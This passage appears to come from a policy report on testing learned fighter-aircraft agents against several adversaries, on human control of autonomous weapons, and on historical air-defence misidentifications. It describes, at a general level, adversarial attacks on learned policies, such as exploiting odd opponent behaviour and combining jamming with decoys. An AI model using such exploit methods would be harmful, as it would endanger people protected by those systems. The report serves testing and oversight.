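DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, or AIR, will use the VENOM aircraft to test agents in larger fights. DARPA's *AIR* lists real sensors, bigger engagements, uncertainty about the enemy and deception as problems that earlier research avoided. DARPA has invested over $132 million in the programme. Valpiani described a sequence much like the training of a human pilot:

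1. Basic flight under AI control.
2. Dogfighting.
3. One against one at growing distances, first within visual range and then beyond it.
4. Two against two.
5. Four against four.

He said that human pilots need perhaps one to two years to become proficient at four-against-four engagements. At some point, the agents will also face electronic warfare and work with simulated weapons and missiles.

By late 2026 the programme seems to have been near the bottom of this ladder. In Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*, Valpiani's successor, Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, still described the move from flying one aircraft to flying several as a "planned evolution". Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* calls combat beyond visual range the next step. Several aircraft did practise tactics together in the October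 flight of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, but that flight belonged to a different programme.

Even the top step would not test an outnumbered agent, because both sides start with the same number of aircraft. An aircraft may end up alone against two opponents after losing its teammates, but this happens unpredictably and probably too rarely to give a useful sample.

Testers could fix this without buying more aircraft. Four F-16s can fly one against three as easily as two against two, and eight can fly two against six. Human fighter pilots already train for "4 v X" missions, in which they don't know how many opponents they will meet. An agent trained and tested only against equal numbers has had no comparable practice.

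Live tests with many aircraft also have limits that simulations don't. Safety rules keep the aircraft a minimum distance apart, so nobody can test ramming or a last-second pass. Each extra opponent needs another jet and crew, so a programme could afford perhaps a few dozen such fights, too few to measure a low failure rate.

A few dozen fights are enough, however, to check a simulator. Before each flight, the testers could simulate the same scenario a thousand times and write down the predicted range for each result, such as the time at which each side detects the other. If one flight in three falls outside a range that should contain 95 per cent of them, the simulator is wrong about something important, and its win rates deserve little trust. This use of flight tests fits one of the two technical aims DARPA lists for AIR, which is models that capture uncertainty and improve with more data.

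### What official guidance requires

US law defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions, with typical military users. An assessment based only on computer modelling or simulation does not count, so simulated win rates can't replace an operational test, however many fights they are based on.

The Pentagon was slow to develop guidance on testing AI. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force* (US National Academies, 2023) found that the Air Force did not yet have a standard, repeatable process for testing these systems. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued Manual 5000.101, which covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A guidebook on testing during development followed in February 2025. In both, testing continues throughout a system's life.

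The most relevant requirement is in Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, which calls for tests against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures. Attackers trained against the agent's frozen policy adapt, at least before the test, as does an experienced pilot who can fly against the same agent for a week, but a scripted opponent does not. The directive does not appear to set a minimum number of opponents or specify whether they should coordinate, so a programme could probably meet the requirement with one clever adversary.

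Allied guidance is similarly general. The British Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), covers the whole life of a system, including its testing. NATO's revised AI strategy of the same year calls for an alliance-wide network for testing and evaluation. General rules are useful because requiring the same number of opponents in tests of a fighter and a mine-hunting boat would make little sense. They also let each programme decide how hard its own test should be.

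DARPA launched its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) in 2025. The programme aims to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses, for AI that the military is about to use in the field. The methods include electronic warfare, cyber attacks, physical changes that mislead a sensor, and attacks on the learned model itself.

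Most published attacks on learned systems take place in a laboratory and use one method at a time. A red team in the field could combine methods, for example by jamming the link between two drones while a decoy lures one drone away. The 2025 study of cooperating agents found that robustness to one kind of disturbance doesn't reliably carry over to another, so testers can't predict the effect of combined attacks by testing each one separately.

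### Testing again after every update

A test result applies to the version tested. When engineers change ordinary software, they can often trace which functions the change affects and focus their testing there. Retraining a neural network may change thousands of parameters at once, and the network can end up responding better to one attack but worse to another. In Gleave and colleagues' experiments, the runner that had learned to handle its adversary got worse against the ordinary blocker.

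The Pentagon's directive therefore requires new tests after changes to a system. How much testing to repeat will soon be a pressing practical question. UA.News reports that Shield AI expects the Air Force will eventually be able to fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day.

The grid test in the earlier plan, for one defender and two attackers, takes about 17 hours on 100 processors, or less than two hours on 1,000, so an air force could repeat it overnight. Training new attackers could take much longer. Live trials against several opponents could not be repeated daily, so a policy that changed every day would never have flown against those opponents in its current form.

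Testers can reduce the work by feeding recorded observations from past flights and simulations to both the old and the new version. Suppose the two versions choose nearly the same action in 99 per cent of cases, and nearly all the other cases involve an attacker coming from behind. Testers could then run most of their new fights with attackers behind the defender. They should also replay every situation in which an earlier version failed. Neither check covers situations missing from the recordings, and a small difference in one early action can put the aircraft in a very different position a minute later.

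Infrequent updates are also risky, because they give an enemy more time to study the policy. A reasonable compromise might be to allow quick updates to parts with a narrow, easily tested job, such as a radar noise filter, and to require the full set of tests before any change to tactics.

### Fewer people to check the tests

Someone also has to judge whether a test was hard enough. In the United States, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, does much of this work. The armed services usually run the tests through their own organisations. The office approves the test plans of major programmes and reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress, independently of the people who develop and buy the weapons.

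In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might be unable to oversee critical programmes adequately.

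The saving from the cut is easier to measure than the damage. Duplicate reviews take time, and the services can still run good tests without a large central office. But independent review matters more when results are secret, because neither the public nor outside researchers can check them. Specialists are also needed to notice that a two-against-two trial is weak evidence of how an aircraft performs when outnumbered, or that a system earned its clean record against scripted opponents. The office had issued the manual on AI less than six months before the cut, which left it with far fewer people to apply the manual.

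### Evidence from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine exposes learned systems to opponents who adapt. The most common example is the small attack drone that a pilot steers by video over a radio link. Jammers near the target can break the link during the last few hundred metres, so developers have added software that tracks the target in the camera image after the pilot has selected it, and steers the drone the rest of the way. A neural network often recognises and tracks the target, but ordinary control rules can do the steering, so the use of these drones tests learned perception more than learned tactics.

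Supporters report very large gains. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. These figures appear to be based on accounts from Ukrainian users and developers rather than a controlled trial.

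Bondar's baseline is itself uncertain. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute did fieldwork in Ukraine for *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025). They found that 60 to 80 per cent of such drones failed to reach their target, depending on the part of the front and the pilots' skill. That would mean 20 to 40 per cent got there, about twice Bondar's figure. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since a drone can reach its target without damaging it.

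Comparing drones with and without the software can also mislead. Units may give the drones with the software to their best pilots, or use them on clear days against vehicles in the open. And when a drone disappears, its pilot often can't tell whether jamming, gunfire or a guidance failure caused the loss.

Both sides have also used a much simpler way to avoid jamming, which is to control a drone through a thin optical fibre that trails behind it instead of by radio. These drones are heavier and the fibre can snag, but armies have used them in large numbers. This suggests that, at least up to 2025, learned guidance was not cheap and reliable enough to replace the fibre.

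There is even less independent evidence about interceptors. A drone that meets a jammer and an interceptor drone on the same flight faces two adversaries at once, possibly coordinated, but public loss figures rarely separate losses by cause.

A fair test of the guidance software would be easy to arrange. A unit could fit it to all its drones and choose at random before each flight whether to switch it on. If the software raised the success rate from 30 to 50 per cent, about 93 flights with it on and 93 with it off would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, a small number in a war that uses thousands of drones a day. Recording whether an interceptor was also present would begin to show how well the software performs against two adversaries.

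## What is meaningful human control, and what do states require?

"Meaningful human control" is the best-known name for the demand that people keep the decision to fire and the responsibility for mistakes when a learned agent flies an armed aircraft. Flight trials can show how well the aircraft fights, but they can't settle who should hold that decision or responsibility. States have debated the idea for more than a decade without agreeing on what it requires, and some major military powers avoid the term.

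### Control over each attack

The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate over autonomous weapons in 2013, in a paper on British policy called *Killer Robots*. The government had promised that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 replied that this promise meant little until the government explained what counted as control, and called for meaningful control over individual attacks.

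Individual attacks matter because the law of war applies to them. The people who plan an attack must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take feasible precautions. If a commander releases the defender for a week with orders to shoot down anything hostile, the commander has chosen to use it, but nobody makes these judgements about any particular attack. It is less clear how much a single attack can include. Shooting down two hostile aircraft that arrive together could reasonably count as one attack, but shooting down a third an hour later and 200 km away could hardly be part of it.

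In 2016 Richard Moyes of Article 36 listed what meaningful human control needs: predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability. This is a useful checklist, but it doesn't explain what makes control meaningful when only some items are present.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an explanation of meaningful human control adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. For a system of people and machines, this becomes two conditions.

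The first requirement, tracking, is that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One way to check this is to change a fact that matters to those people and see whether the behaviour changes too.

Suppose a commander sends the defender to stop two attackers from reaching a base. Attacker 2 turns for home, and an airliner appears near where the radar last detected attacker 2. The commander now has a very strong reason for the defender not to shoot at the airliner. The defender satisfies the tracking condition if it holds fire, either because its software can tell the two aircraft apart or because it asks a person. It fails the condition if it shoots at whatever is closest to attacker 2's expected position, even if it learned to do that in training.

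Tracking therefore doesn't require a person to approve every shot, but it can require more than a good win rate. The simulated runner that Gleave and colleagues attacked fell over because of its opponent's odd posture, which none of the runner's builders would consider a reason to fall. Attackers who found a similar weakness in the defender could draw its fire toward an aircraft that the defender's commander wants to spare. The defender would then have escaped human control, which it would not have done by simply losing to better attackers.

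The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Suppose the defender shoots down a friendly aircraft while two attackers close in from opposite sides. The engineers knew that the defender confused targets whose paths crossed, but they knew nothing about this mission. The commander, who knew a friendly aircraft was nearby, had seen only tests against one opponent. Neither had enough information to foresee the accident. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for cases in which nobody can predict a machine's learned behaviour well enough to be fairly blamed for it. An air force could close the gap in this case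 by making one officer responsible for comparing each mission with the tested conditions.

### Why pressing a button may not be enough

Suppose the rules require an operator to approve every shot. The screen shows two symbols marked "hostile", and the operator has five seconds to press a button. If the software had mislabelled an airliner, the operator would see the same symbol and approve the shot. Because the approval depends only on the label, it doesn't check whether the tracking software is right.

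It may not help with tracing either. An operator who never learned when the labels are unreliable can't foresee the mistake, and possibly nobody else can. Investigators might still blame the operator, as the last person to touch the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

| Arrangement | Tracking | Tracing |
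|---|---|---|
| An operator has five seconds to approve each shot on the basis of a label | Fails if a wrong label would get the same approval | Fails if nobody responsible knows when labels are wrong |
| Nobody approves shots, but a commander who knows the test results restricts the defender to an empty stretch of sea for 20 minutes | Can hold | Can hold |
| Its engineers understand the defender very well, but it can't recognise aircraft it should spare | Fails | Can hold |
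| The defender has always spared the right aircraft, but nobody knows why | Seems to hold | Fails |

Approval is worth much more when the operator has independent information and enough time to use it. Experiments are needed to find out whether operators still have both when several aircraft attack at once.

The account sets no threshold for how many reasons a system must respond to, or how reliably. It also doesn't settle whose reasons take priority when they conflict, for instance if the engineers built the defender to preserve itself and the commander wants to sacrifice it. A defender that faithfully carries out a criminal order is under close control in the ordinary sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven exclude this case by requiring the system to respond to moral reasons, but somebody then has to decide which reasons those are.

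### The Red Cross proposal

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on use where civilians are present. It also wants people to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

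The committee's main reason is practical. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. This makes the harm to civilians hard to judge.

A fight between aircraft over open sea would satisfy the proposed limits more easily than most fighting on land. A fighter is an object even with a pilot on board, so the ban on targeting people probably wouldn't apply. The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to interpret. If it required people to predict every manoeuvre, it would rule out nearly every learned agent, because nobody can predict every manoeuvre of a learned defender against two attackers who use a new tactic. It makes more sense to require that people can predict what the defender will shoot at, and where, because the law protects civilians however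 the aircraft manoeuvres.

### States for and against a treaty

Around 100 states want binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (2026). Many supporters combine bans with limits, much as the ICRC does. Some give a moral reason that would apply even to a perfectly accurate weapon. Egypt's representative, for example, argued in a 2023 debate that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people. Even Ukraine, which has a strong military interest in autonomy, supports or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

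The United States, Russia and Israel oppose this approach. One argument for their position is that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, so a commander who launches an indiscriminate attack breaks the law whatever the weapon. Another is that autonomy could reduce civilian harm. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump writes that AI can make operations more precise and keep the United States ahead of its competitors.

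Speed is a third reason. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine. According to the revised doctrine, a shift is expected from people starting actions to AI starting them under human monitoring, and faster warfare may require completely autonomous systems. In reply, a Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

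Türkiye accepts words such as "control", but its delegation told the expert group, according to a United Nations transcript, that these words create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. China supports a ban, but its 2022 working paper described the unacceptable weapons very narrowly. Among other things, they must be impossible to stop once they have started. A defender with a working off switch would not fit that description, even if its supervisor never had time to use it.

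Both camps broadly agree that the law's duties fall on people, not machines. They disagree about how far in advance a person may make the required judgements. If a commander can make them before take-off for every aircraft the defender might meet, existing law may be enough. If someone has to reconsider when a third aircraft appears, the defender needs a working radio link and a supervisor with time to think, and a treaty could require both.

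### The American directive

The main US policy, the Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People can exercise judgment before launch, by deciding where to send an aircraft and against what targets, so the phrase doesn't necessarily require them to control it afterwards. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop.

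The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets once activated. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person can stop before it does unacceptable damage.

Some autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The official responsible for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The official responsible for research must also approve the first time, and the official responsible for acquisition the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate judgment and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

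| How the defender works | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A person selects both attackers, and the aircraft pursues and shoots them | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The aircraft selects attacking drones to protect itself, and a supervisor can stop it | Operator-supervised, defensive | No |
| The aircraft patrols and attacks hostile aircraft it finds, and a supervisor can stop it | Operator-supervised, offensive | Yes |
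| The same patrol, but nobody can stop the aircraft | Autonomous | Yes |

The line between the first row and the others is less clear when there are several opponents. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as one specific target group, so a person can select both attackers at once. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in Just Security, gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is uncertain whether the drones may search for individual tanks. The same problem arises if the two attackers separate and a third aircraft appears between them.

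The exemption for defensive weapons also covers supervised systems that protect bases and crewed ships or aircraft from "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack threatens to overwhelm the defence by using many weapons at once. The exemption makes sense because a ship's crew can't approve each shot at twenty incoming missiles. But it means a learned system can go without senior review in a situation where evidence of its robustness is especially weak.

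The exemption doesn't remove the duty to test against adaptive adversaries. Testers must also look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, such as two drones drifting into a formation nobody designed. The required standard is "sufficient confidence", with no numerical threshold, so officials must judge whether a 95 per cent survival rate against one clever attacker is enough for a defender to pass.

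A much more concrete rule requires a weapon to stop or ask an operator if it can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If attacker 2 flees across the boundary, the defender has to turn back or ask for instructions, and it must turn back if the enemy is jamming its radio. Engineers could enforce this rule with run-time assurance, but attackers who knew about the rule could take refuge beyond the boundary.

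### Revisions and gaps in the directive

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012. The 2023 revision expanded it from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flow chart and a working group to support the reviews. According to Breaking Defense (2023), experts thought the revision clarified the process without adding major new limits.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision because it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. It also asked the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit waivers. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A law now requires the Pentagon to give the defence committees in Congress its reasons within 30 days of any waiver (text reproduced by ETO, a research group that collects AI policies). DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon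 reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not comment publicly on the review of any particular weapon.

Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. Senator Gallego (2026) asked whether the Pentagon could analyse the risks properly in that time. He was concerned about friendly fire and about enemies manipulating hastily fielded systems to cause accidents. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate bill that would set more detailed rules, but the bill's passage was uncertain.

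In February 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over, among other things, the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Hegseth then told his department to designate it a supply-chain risk. Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, present this as largely a response to the dispute.

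### Legal review of a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from which the British organisation takes its name, requires states to review new weapons and determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers look for specific bans, such as the one on blinding lasers, and then ask whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering or is indiscriminate by nature. States conduct these reviews themselves and do not have to publish them. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's directive requires legal reviews anyway, including for modified weapons.

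A legal review of an ordinary missile stays valid for a long time because the missile's accuracy and warhead don't change much. Lawyers can't tell what a learned agent will attack by reading its policy, so they have to rely on tests. Retraining the agent can make the test results outdated without any visible change to the aircraft.

If every retrained version counts as a new weapon, each of the overnight updates Shield AI hopes for would need a legal review. If none does, the agent could gradually become very different from the one the lawyers approved. Suppose each update changes the defender's action in an independently chosen 1 per cent of situations. After 50 updates, the defender could act differently from the reviewed version in up to about 39 per cent of situations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Reviewers should therefore compare each version with the last one they approved, not only with the one before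 it.

Under the US directive, an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if it differs so substantially from what was approved that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Relevant differences include changes in its algorithms, its targets and the countermeasures officials expect from the enemy. A defender could therefore need a new review, even with unchanged software, if the enemy began to attack in coordinated pairs. That would happen only if the original approval was specific, such as one for "up to two attackers without a shared plan". An approval for "air combat" would still cover the new tactic.

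A legal reviewer could use the same method and approve a set of conditions along with the weapon. Engineers could then retrain the agent freely as long as tests showed it still met those conditions. The method would not suit an agent that keeps learning during combat, since its behaviour could change after the last test.

Reviewers are also under pressure to work faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons that gives lawyers 10 days for a review once they have the necessary information. It also forbids repeat safety reviews of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Ten days may be enough for a net launcher or a familiar gun, but for learned software that has to pick out hostile drones in a crowded sky, lawyers would need the results of adversarial tests beforehand. Someone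 would also have to decide whether retraining is a material change.

### Where the UN talks stand

Most of the diplomacy takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts had the task of drafting elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding.

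The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text, status date* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Read literally, the "and" would exclude a defender that waits for a person to identify hostile aircraft, even if it then decides by itself which of them to attack. The wording was provisional because the group treated nothing as agreed until everything was agreed.

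Delegates worked with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead of "meaningful human control". They were still debating what it meant in September 2025, according to *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The group's *CCW Report* records that, before the March 2026 session, some participants wanted stronger wording to make clear that people must always retain judgement and control. At that session, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed a passage in the draft that rules out transferring responsibility and accountability to machines (*Box V*, 2026). But the passage doesn't ensure that anyone understands the machine well enough to satisfy the tracing condition.

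The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a later meeting (United Nations transcript, 2026). The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day, when the text was not yet public (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, that had said by August they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's work.

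In October, 163 states in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). Support had hardly changed since 2023, when the committee approved its first resolution on these weapons by 164 votes to 5, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. But the 2023 resolution, which the United States supported, mainly asked for states' views and a report, so comparing the two votes does not reliably show how opinion has changed.

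The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding instrument, but the conference did not agree to them. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the parties agreed that the experts should develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, and the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, since the parties have moved from drafting elements to developing an instrument, but any party can still prevent it from becoming law.

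InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials think states should prepare for a process outside the convention. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines came about this way. Its supporters got a strong treaty quickly, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could bind many states that might buy the weapons but leave out several that build them.

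### Is the term too vague to apply?

Critics of "meaningful human control" object that nobody can tell whether a weapon satisfies it. Engineers can't design for "meaningful", and two honest lawyers could reach opposite conclusions about the same defender. The American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is also vague, so vagueness is a poor reason to prefer one phrase to the other. Just Security notes that the American phrase has no agreed definition, and that the US mission to the UN defended that flexibility in 2016, arguing that the right level depends on the situation.

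Supporters can reply that law often relies on standards that depend on context. Drivers and surgeons both have to take reasonable care, which means different things on a motorway and in an operating theatre. The law of war forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, but gives no formula for the comparison. Soldiers and courts have applied this rule for decades, although they often disagree about particular attacks.

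The comparison is only partly reassuring, because courts have defined "reasonable care" through a huge number of public decisions, whereas armed forces keep most weapon reviews secret. Vague wording also lets states sign the same text with different intentions. Türkiye can accept "control" on the understanding that it adds nothing to existing law, while other states hope it will require a person to supervise every attack.

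Road law deals with this problem by combining a general duty to drive carefully with specific rules such as speed limits. States could do the same for uncrewed fighters by combining a general duty of human control with limits on the duration and area of each mission and on the number of attackers one supervisor may handle. The limit on attackers would have to come from experiments with real supervisors.

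## Can people keep control when several adversaries act at once?

When several adversaries attack at once, a human supervisor has less time for each decision. Air-defence crews have made fatal mistakes under that kind of time pressure, even with systems that did not learn. Experiments suggest that requiring a person's approval is a weak check when the software is usually right. Limits set in advance can help, provided the attackers can't create situations the limits don't cover.

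### Fifty seconds for five decisions

Suppose five attackers are 30 km away and approaching at 600 metres per second, so they will arrive in 50 seconds. An operator who judges them one at a time, taking 15 seconds for each, would need 75 seconds for all five. The operator can judge only three before the attackers arrive.

The operator actually has less time than this, because the defender's missiles also need time to fly. If the defender has to fire before the attackers come within 12 km, the operator has 30 seconds and can make two decisions.

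| Change | Decisions possible before the attackers arrive |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| A better display cuts each decision to 10 seconds | 5 |
| Two operators share the work | 6 |
| Two operators, who lose 5 seconds per decision agreeing who takes which attacker | 4 |
| The radar detects the attackers at 45 km | 5 |
| The operator makes one decision for the whole group | 1, but only 1 is needed |

The attackers can cancel most of these gains by adding aircraft or cheap decoys. Arriving together also helps them a great deal, because one operator would have time for all five if they came just seven seconds apart.

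Delegating to the software saves the most time, but the outcome then depends on how the software handles a track (an object that it follows) that nobody has reviewed. Suppose one of the five tracks is an airliner that the software has labelled hostile, and the operator reviews three at random. The operator has a 40 per cent chance of not reviewing the airliner. If the software waits for approval, the airliner is safe, but one or two attackers get through unopposed. If it fires unless someone objects, it stops those attackers but has at least a 40 per cent chance of shooting at the airliner.

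### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a radar and weapons-control system that can track many objects at once.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports that the ship was also in a gunfight with small Iranian boats. The crew of a nearby frigate had counted 13 of them. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and an Iranian patrol plane was flying to the west. The captain was also directing two other warships.

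The ship's recordings show an airliner climbing steadily on a normal commercial route. A military identification code appeared once, and an operator took it as the code of an F-14 fighter. The code may have come from an aircraft on the ground, because the operator's equipment kept receiving signals from near the airfield after the airliner had left.

Another operator then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his display would have shown it climbing. The air-defence officer passed this on to the captain without checking his own display. The large screens the captain was watching could not show altitude in real time.

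Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. The captain had known about the aircraft for about four minutes, but most of his attention was on the boats, which left him less than a minute to decide. He practised "command by negation", in which subordinates carry on unless the commander objects. This is close to supervising a machine whose actions a person can veto, and it works only if the commander has correct information and time to use it.

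The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. His superiors disagreed about how much the false report of a descent had mattered. General George Crist thought it might have been pivotal, and censured the air-defence officer. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at the airliner's true height could still have attacked. He put the main responsibility on Iran and had the censure withdrawn.

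If Crowe's account was right, showing altitude on the large screen, as he also recommended, might not have saved the airliner. His account deserves some caution because the US military was judging its own crew. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged that the cruiser had been in Iranian waters at the time.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

In March 2003 a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery was following up to 50 tracks, and its newly trained operators had less than a minute to decide, according to FlightGlobal. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the system classifying the aircraft and the aircraft being destroyed. The figures may measure different things, since the longer one includes the missile's flight and any time before the crew began to look at the track.

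The symbol on the screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was heading straight for the battery. The UK Ministry of Defence found that the crew queried the aircraft's identification equipment, got no reply, and fired in self-defence within their rules.

British investigators blamed the misidentification on a combination of factors. A minister's statement in Hansard (2004) lists the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment and the wide criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* adds the rules of engagement, the crew's training and "autonomous" operation. FlightGlobal (2004) explains that "autonomous" meant the battery was working without its normal communications equipment. Its crew therefore lacked information that other units could have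 given them.

In April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that officers who believed they were tracking a ballistic missile ordered the launchers made ready. The officers thought they could still decide whether to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and the missiles launched at once.

Another US fighter bombed a Patriot radar that was mistakenly tracking it. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that Patriots apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles during the invasion. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, which therefore made up 18 per cent of the eleven objects they destroyed.

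A large share of alarms can be false even when the software rarely makes a mistake. Suppose friendly aircraft make 40,000 flights while the enemy fires nine missiles, and the software mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. The crew can expect four false alarms along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the alarms are false.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed all three cases. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. It also criticised the identification systems and the failure to combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as saying the problem was "not exactly a surprise".

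### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg fired at two US F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet, whose crew of two ejected and survived. The other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

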